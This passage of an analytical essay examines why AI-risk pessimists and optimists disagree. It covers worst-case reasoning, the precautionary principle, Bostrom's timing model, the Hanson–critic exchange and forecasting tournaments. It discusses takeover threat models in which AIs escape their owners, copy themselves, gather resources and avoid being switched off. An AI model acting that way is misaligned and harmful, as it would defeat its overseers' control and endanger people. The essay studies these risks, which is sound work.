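0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.5%

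This is about fifty times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. But the 5% also needs to be justified, because a pessimist can't raise every low estimate just by pointing out that it might be wrong.

### Planning for the worst case

Sociologists were arguing about how to treat improbable disasters well before the current AI debate. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) defends what he calls possibilistic thinking, which emphasises consequences over probabilities. A planner using this approach asks what would happen if the power grid failed for six months, however unlikely that is. His later article *Possibilistic thinking* adds that planners can't rely on probabilities alone, because large disasters are too rare to provide a meaningful distribution of past events.

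In an interview about the book, Clarke said that he wanted to balance probabilistic thinking, not replace it. He gave the example of life insurance. People call those who go without it irresponsible, even though they will probably not die today.

Life insurance fits the threshold rule well. A parent can learn what to insure against by imagining an early death, but whether to buy also depends on the premium, and few people would pay half the payout every year. Clarke's better example is Hurricane Katrina. Before the storm, he had described a flood in New Orleans much like the one it caused. By his account, engineers could have kept the water out, and researchers had already worked out how many residents would not leave. Officials could have used that knowledge to prepare without knowing which year the flood would come.

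In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, Furedi objects that people who ask what could possibly go wrong often end up treating those outcomes as likely. Worse, they can treat a lack of knowledge as a reason to act. When a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, he replied that absence of evidence was not evidence of absence. President George W. Bush said the country could not wait for final proof. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons.

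Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, gives the related example of the "1% doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which held that the government should respond to a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Under the threshold rule, replacing 1% with 100% would justify spending up to a hundred times as much as the risk warrants.

Furedi's criticism is right about policies like these, but it is less effective against Clarke, who doesn't want planners to ignore likelihood. It also gives people little guidance when nobody can calculate a probability. Furedi's opening example of precautionary thinking is a 2008 report which warned that a serious disease outbreak could push the world economy into depression within 18 months because governments had prepared badly. That didn't happen in that time, but Covid-19 did enormous damage about a decade later.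 His main example of needless alarm is the Y2K computer bug. He documents plenty of exaggeration, including an economist's warning of famine in the United States, but doesn't estimate what would have happened if programmers hadn't fixed the dates.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objects more precisely in *Worst-Case Thinking* that imagining disasters is "only half of the cost-benefit equation" and can support either side of any argument. For example, a nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a society might run short of power and collapse. One reader added that planners should also ask how well a protective measure would work and what it would cost. A comet could devastate North America, but if nothing would stop it, no amount of spending on protection is worthwhile.

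Schneier thinks that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. This rule doesn't settle who has the burden of proof for AI, because a company that builds a machine more capable than people and a government that passes a law against it are both changing the status quo.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which the European Union has adopted, raises the same difficulty. Furedi quotes a modest version, under which uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious or irreversible risks. This is compatible with the threshold rule, which doesn't require proof of harm. A 2% risk can justify a policy even though the catastrophe probably won't happen.

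Under a stronger version of the precautionary principle, people facing uncertainty and possible destruction should always err on the side of caution. But it isn't clear which choice is the cautious one. Building advanced AI might cause extinction, while refusing to build it might leave people without the means to stop an engineered pandemic. The political theorist David Runciman, whom Furedi quotes, complains that the principle is presented as a way of evaluating risk yet requires treating some risks as not worth weighing. Someone who applies it only to the danger from AI has already decided that the pandemic danger doesn't count.

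### Pascal's mugging

Optimists sometimes accuse pessimists of using enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because an eternity in heaven is worth more than anything they could lose by believing. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that many religions promise such an eternity, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over another. In Pascal's mugging, a variation that Yudkowsky named, a stranger asks for your money and promises to use magic powers to do an astronomical amount of good in return. If you decide only by multiplying the good by its probability, a large enough promise will always persuade you to pay.

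The threshold rule can go wrong in the same way, because c is the policy's cost as a share of what is at stake. Suppose a policy halves the risk and costs 1% of the world's output for ten years, or a tenth of one year's output in total. If only the next 40 years are at stake, c is 0.25% and the threshold is 0.5%. If a billion years of civilisation are at stake, the threshold falls to one in five billion. Almost any frightening story could then justify the policy, and an equally far-fetched story about harm from the policy could justify abandoning it.

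This objection applies to anyone who concludes that governments must act merely because a catastrophe is possible and the future at stake is vast, but not to someone who puts the risk at 33%, or even at 1%. People routinely insure against events less likely than that.

Hanson objects that the pessimists' calculation assumes a slower society would still make the same total progress, only later. He fears that restrictions could stop much of that progress altogether, as he thinks fear of nuclear disasters did with nuclear power for seventy years. If he is right, the loss is a fixed share of the future's value, however long the future lasts. Suppose a slowdown has a 2% chance of permanently halving that value. Then c is 1%, and a policy that halves the risk has a threshold of 2%.

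This is a good reply to anyone who thinks delay does almost no harm, but the 2% is invented, and Hanson would need evidence for a real figure. Nuclear power proves that regulation can hold a technology back for decades, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that the loss is permanent. France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity.

### What delay costs people alive today

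Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delay is harmful even without considering the distant future. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they can expect about 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

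(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. But Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so he also asks how long to wait while researchers make it safer. Waiting is most useful when safety improves at a moderate or fairly slow pace. If it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best delay is at most a few years. He often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns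 that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

His assumption of a constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. With an average of 40 years left, a constant rate means that 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting a year would then be worthwhile only if it cut a 20% risk to below about 18%. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, cutting the risk to about 19.4% would be enough.

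A larger limitation is that Bostrom counts only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. His 2003 research found that, if future generations counted too, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could disagree about whether to launch now because one counts only the living and the other also counts future generations.

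## Whether the difference in role explains the disagreement

If pessimists and optimists talk past each other because they use history for different purposes, we should expect pessimists to claim only that a catastrophe is possible, and optimists to grant this and argue about how often catastrophes happen. We should also expect their estimates to move closer together when somebody points out the difference.

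### Hanson and his critic

In March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Robin Hanson restated his reasons for doubting that AI would take over, and a critic answered him in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. In the comments, Hanson complained that the critic seemed to have only "logical possibility" to support several unlikely assumptions. His complaint closely matches the hypothesis, but the rest of the exchange fits it much less well.

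The critic begins by asking when anyone should apply Hanson's growth trend, under which the next economic transition would take about a decade. Suppose the United States accidentally drops a 100-megaton bomb on New York, and we want to know whether everyone on Earth will die. We would work out how much energy the bomb releases and how losing the region would affect everyone else. Nobody would argue that a change that takes minutes would break the trend because economic transitions take years. The critic suspects that we know the growth trend is irrelevant here only because we have already thought about causes.

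The critic accepts the outside view only as a way to correct a known bias. For example, if people who expect to finish a project in a month usually take a year, they should plan for longer.

The bomb example shows that choosing a trend requires some knowledge of causes. But physicists understand bombs well enough to do without trends, and nobody understands future AI that well. A long chain of reasoning about a machine nobody has built is also prone to bias, so by the critic's own standard the outside view may have some use here. This part of the dispute is about whether past frequencies are worth anything without a causal model, not whether a catastrophe is possible.

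Hanson and the critic address different questions about control. Hanson argues that people could live well among AI-run organisations even if a few escaped their owners, provided each was a small part of the economy. The critic replies that anyone who gets to study such a world will already know the pessimists were wrong. Hanson is describing what happens if no single AI races ahead, but the critic wants to know why none will. The critic says this is why much of Hanson's post is "talking past us doomers".

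Much the same thing happens with Hanson's comparison to the year 1500, when people could have done little to prepare to control modern weapons. The critic agrees that control is hard to plan for, but adds that AI may be far cleverer than any team of geniuses, that failure would probably mean extinction, and that all this may happen within a decade or two. Hanson accepts none of these claims, so repeating them gives him no reason to change his mind.

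Hanson also points out that people have panicked about automation roughly every thirty years since the 1930s, and that machines didn't take all the jobs. The critic sees no lesson in this, because the danger begins only when AI passes a threshold somewhere near human ability. Similarly, adding uranium to a pile does little until the chain reaction can sustain itself. If there is such a threshold, a safe record below it is weak evidence about what happens above it. The uranium example shows that thresholds exist in physics, but the critic still needs a reason to expect one in AI.

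### What they actually disagree about

The critic's answers to Hanson's list of requirements for a takeover mostly appeal to superintelligence. Hanson says a venture would have to keep rivals from copying its key innovation, and the critic replies that a superintelligent AI could build its own economy from scratch. Hanson also says the venture would have to coordinate enormous operations, which the critic says a superintelligence would find easy. A commenter objected that an AI has these powers only after it has pulled far ahead, so those powers can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

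This is a good objection. In the best reply, which doesn't mention superintelligence, a reader argued that AI developers had no reliable measure of dangerous abilities, nothing that would automatically stop a training run, and managers who would probably carry on if the model seemed fine. Another reader questioned Hanson's confidence in software testing. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software that much of the internet relied on, went unnoticed for about two years, and the equally serious Log4Shell for about seven. These cases prove that testers can miss a serious fault for years, but they don't show how often this happens.

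When Hanson complained about logical possibility, he also said that the critic called his estimates from historical trends arbitrary but offered no other way to make them. The critic answered that the possible AI designs include simple ones that could plan how to bring about almost any state of the universe, and asked why it should take developers long to reach one.

Hanson has a point here, because he had asked about speed, and the claim that such designs exist is about possibility. Some molecule could presumably cure each kind of cancer, but chemists can't infer from that how long they will have to search. Asking why the path should be long doesn't provide an estimate, so Hanson's is the only one in the discussion.

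But the critic also claimed much more than possibility. They wrote that they couldn't see why there was more than a 90% chance of progress continuing at a survivable pace, which suggests a risk of at least 10%. They also objected when Hanson compared worriers to people who accept Pascal's wager, saying that most worriers put the near-term risk at 5% or more. Hanson had agreed before the argument started that the scenario was possible. So in this exchange, only the optimist behaves as the hypothesis predicts.

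The substantive disagreement between Hanson and his critic is about rapid self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable so quickly that it overtakes everyone else's systems before they can respond. The critic calls this a "huge crux", meaning a question whose answer would change their view, and complains that Hanson's post leaves out his case against it. Hanson replied that he had spent a large part of the post on it. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies the premises of those arguments as definitional, factual, causal or moral. By that scheme, Hanson and his critic disagree about a causal premise.

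Yudkowsky had argued that humans outthink chimpanzees mainly because of better mental algorithms, since evolution could have produced a merely larger brain much sooner. If better algorithms made that much difference once, they might do so again in a machine. One reader thinks two later books count strongly against this argument. *The Secret of Our Success*, by Joseph Henrich, traces human uniqueness mainly to the way people pass on knowledge. *The Human Advantage*, by Suzana Herculano-Houzel, shows that large primates need more than eight hours a day to find and eat enough food. A bigger brain might therefore have been very useful and still have evolved slowly, because it needed so much food.

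This evidence weakens one argument for a sudden leap but doesn't rule out a leap, since a company can give an AI more electricity far more easily than an ape can find more fruit. Still, it addresses the point in dispute. The two sides could have agreed on the difference between what can happen and what often happens without addressing that point.

### Pessimists who count and optimists who cite a single case

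Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, often asks people how many cases they know of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He says there are very few, and he can think of only one, a baby controlling its mother. Hinton is a pessimist who argues from frequency, and anyone who argues that way needs a reference class.

If the class includes pairs of people, it contains many cases of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, because plenty of managers have cleverer staff. Hinton could reply that the gap between a manager and a brilliant engineer is tiny compared with the one he fears. But once we exclude small gaps, nearly all the remaining pairs consist of humans and some other animal. Humans are in control in all of these, so thousands of them are not much better evidence than the single comparison with gorillas.

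Hinton has also used his exception as an optimistic possibility proof. In 2025 he suggested giving AIs something like a mother's instinct to care for her child, because the mother and baby show that a less intelligent being can influence a more intelligent one.

A reader commenting on the exchange with Hanson made another pessimistic argument from frequency. Hanson expects each AI venture to remain a small part of the economy. The reader pointed out that a handful of products dominate operating systems, web browsers, search engines and databases, and thought it quite likely that one AI would have more than 40% of its market. The reply is useful because its reference class is close to AI and anyone can check the figures, but a large market share is very different from the power to overthrow everyone else.

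Optimists also use possibility proofs. Hanson notes that large organisations are already, in effect, superintelligent compared with a single person, and that people mostly keep them under control. That control is imperfect, since managers take more for themselves than the owners would like and generals sometimes seize whole countries. But competition keeps the losses tolerable, and Hanson thinks people could still prosper if AIs made those losses two or four times as large.

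Hanson's argument proves that people can control something more capable than any one of them. The critic accepts that organisations are somewhat superintelligent, but answers that we learn very little from managing a group of humans about managing an AI far cleverer than any human group. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that economists who study how employers control employees and other agents haven't found cleverer agents harder to control. But those agents were all human, so that research has the same limit. Optimists and pessimists may both be unable to infer much about a large gap in ability from cases where the gap is modest, such as the pessimists' examples of chimpanzees and leopards.

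People have also made existence arguments about values. Most children grow up with values decent enough to live among others, although nobody writes those values into their brains. Barnett thinks such learning may be a better guide to AI than evolution is, and he uses his golden retriever to make a similar point about animals. A sceptic in a later forecasting study expected AI to "grow up" in the human value system because developers would train it on human data. Every decent adult is proof that a learner can acquire decent values. But children have brains that evolved for living in groups, and some people with ordinary upbringings become tyrants.

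Optimists also have to extend their existence arguments further than pessimists do, since a single failure of control might be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose people build fifty AIs that could each take over, and each has an independent 98% chance of staying under control. The chance that all fifty stay under control is only 36%. Hanson answers that the other forty-nine would contain the one that failed, much as the world economy survives when one organisation suffers a coup. The argument then returns to whether one AI could outgrow all the rest.

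Hanson's interview with AI Impacts includes another misunderstanding that the hypothesis doesn't explain. He thought the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was arguing that very intelligent AIs would be especially hard for their owners to control, and he answered with research on employers and agents. Hanson says Christiano replied that he hadn't been making that kind of argument, which left Hanson baffled. They had misunderstood each other about how things would go wrong, and neither had confused a possible event with a frequent one.

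### Forecasters who had time to talk

Arguments on blogs are a poor test of whether explanation helps, because people can stop reading whenever they like. Forecasting tournaments are a better test, since the organisers can pay people to engage with each other and can record their estimates before and after they do.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held with 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events over short periods. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster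 put it at 0.38%.

Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance of a lesser disaster caused by AI, called a catastrophe. The median estimate was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the experts expected about a quarter of catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters about a sixth. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

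Some readers doubted that the participants had really understood each other. Scott Alexander suggested that many had never encountered the arguments for AI risk before and had too little time to absorb them among a dozen other subjects. The institute's researchers designed a second study partly to test this doubt, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024.

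The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held regular one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

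All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Permanent loss of control didn't count if enough people survived in reasonable prosperity, so the figures leave out part of what pessimists fear.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
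|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. The sceptics had little to do with this small change. Three participants were reacting to the news, and said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One gave no reason, and one had come to think that AI might take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it. The sixth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived. That frequency is a base rate, and if the hypothesis were right, a pessimist would have little reason to revise an estimate because of one.

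### Whether they knew the difference

Each group could describe the other's arguments well. One of the sceptics' arguments was almost exactly the distinction between possibility and frequency. They granted that an AI might seek power whatever its final goal, but said that theory showed only that this could happen, not that it was likely. The concerned participants understood this. When the researchers asked them for the sceptics' best arguments, one wrote that a story about how a catastrophe could happen "is not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast".

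So people on both sides had heard of the difference, could state it fairly, and still finished with estimates more than 150 times apart. This is the best available evidence that pointing out the difference does little to reduce the disagreement. It is not conclusive, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose 22 people who disagreed strongly and did not run a comparison in which only some of them discussed the difference. Pointing it out might help people who have thought about AI only briefly, rather than for years.

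The sceptics also accepted much more than bare possibility. The researchers asked when, if ever, AI would have as much power relative to humans as humans have relative to other species. The median answer was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. Three sceptics said it would never happen, but most expected something very like the conclusion of the second species argument, centuries later than the concerned did. Some participants added that this would not necessarily be bad.

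A sceptic who expects AI to gain such power must think the pessimists' mechanism is at least as likely as not to be possible. A perfect possibility proof could therefore at most double that sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. An estimate of 0.12% would rise to no more than 0.24%, far below 20%.

The concerned participants argued partly from frequency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes them as starting from the view that a more intelligent species has "often" caused the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. Both views are claims about how often things happen, but the two groups counted different past events. They agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.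 The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside something cleverer.

They also differed about what happens by default. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong before everyone died, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for people to survive. Suppose there are five such things, each with an independent 50% chance. The risk of extinction is about 3% if all five must go wrong for everyone to die, and about 97% if all five must go right for people to survive. The estimates in this example differ only because the two sides disagree about which outcome needs a special explanation, and neither side has made a mistake about what is possible or about any single probability.

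### Looking for a question that would settle it

The main task was to find cruxes, meaning here questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

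Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect of this question on every pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The table shows the result for the pair in the middle of the range.

| What the testers conclude by 2030 | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer yet | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| AI can do all three | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
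| AI can't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the testers find the dangerous abilities, the two participants end up further apart, because the concerned one becomes much more worried and the sceptic's view hardly changes. The gap shrinks only if the abilities don't appear. Both participants thought this outcome more likely, so on average they could expect the result to narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or roughly 5% of its size.

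Arithmetic explains part of this disappointing result. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Anyone who starts with a very low estimate must therefore expect most evidence to leave it nearly unchanged. The median sceptic said the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the testers found all three abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

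The two sides relied on different experts as well as different precedents, so some evidence would affect them differently. The concerned participants would become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about this said it wouldn't affect them at all, because those researchers had never convinced them.

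The two sides disagreed less when asked about a longer period. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

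The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The sceptics are more optimistic than the concerned participants about this century, but nearly as gloomy over a thousand years. Much of the dispute is about when AI will become powerful enough to do such harm. The size of the gap also depends on which outcomes are counted. Before 2100, the concerned group's estimate is more than 150 times the sceptics' for extinction or collapse, but about five times for the wider set of outcomes. The groups still disagree strongly about whether AI would kill nearly everyone soon.

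A reader of the institute's summary suggested that the hypothesis has cause and effect reversed, and that people adopt their roles because they already disagree about the future. Nobody has built a technology that could kill everyone, or one that could run its own supply chains without people. Someone who expects this to continue can point to the record, but someone who expects it to change has to explain why, which usually takes a theory with several steps. This explanation fits the study better, since it accounts for why the concerned participants relied more on theory even though they also used frequencies, and why understanding each other's arguments changed so little.

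Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is good reason to make them, and thought it a very bad sign that the concerned participants had failed to persuade people with such good forecasting records. How bad a sign this is depends on whether people who forecast other things well also forecast AI well.

### What forecasting records add

Despite their records, the superforecasters have not predicted the speed of AI progress well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters underestimated them most. The superforecasters also predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International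 Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yet over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared newer forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies were already earning at an annual rate of $100 billion in July.

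Experts could be just as wrong about particular achievements. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Hanson's forecast also looks worse now than when he made it. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He took the outside view, reasoning that earlier AI booms had also produced impressive demonstrations and then faded, and that most innovation consists of many small steps, so he saw no reason to expect human-level AI to arrive suddenly. He said he would be very surprised to meet a broadly experienced AI researcher who thought the field was close to it. Seven years later, the chief scientists of several leading AI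 companies signed Jack Clark's statement that their companies could be close to automating AI research.

This is a serious failure for one use of the outside view, the assumption that AI will keep progressing at the pace of earlier decades, but not for base rates in general. Todd blames some of his underestimates on expecting the faster progress since 2024 to fall back towards the older trend. Extending the recent trend would have given better forecasts, so forecasters again had to choose which part of the past to use.

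Forecasts of speed are also much easier to test than forecasts of catastrophe. New benchmark scores appear every few months, and a forecaster who expected 30% when the answer was 90% was plainly wrong. There are no such interim results for extinction. Suppose the concerned group's 20% risk is spread evenly from 2023 to 2100. The chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a catastrophe is then about 99%, compared with almost 100% at the sceptics' 0.12%. Survival so far therefore favours the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.01, far too little to change anyone's mind. If the danger begins only when AI becomes much more capable, survival until now is even weaker evidence.

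The errors about speed still matter indirectly, because some sceptics gave low estimates partly because they thought 2100 was too early for AI to be dangerous enough. If faster progress moved everything they expected by 2200 forward to 2100, adding their medians for the two periods would give a roughly 20% chance of a bad outcome this century, up from 7.6%. The increase is large, but it applies to the wider set of outcomes, not to extinction alone.

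Faster progress in the laboratory may not bring those dates forward by as much. The sceptics had other reasons to expect a delay, such as slow adoption, difficult robotics and the many tasks that would still need people. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. If the use of AI continues to lag behind its abilities, sceptics could be roughly right about when AI will rival humans in power, even if they were badly wrong about benchmarks.

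The results don't confirm the pessimists' whole view either. Someone who foresaw rapid progress judged AI's capabilities well, but whether an AI would use them against people depends on its goals, which test scores and revenue don't measure.
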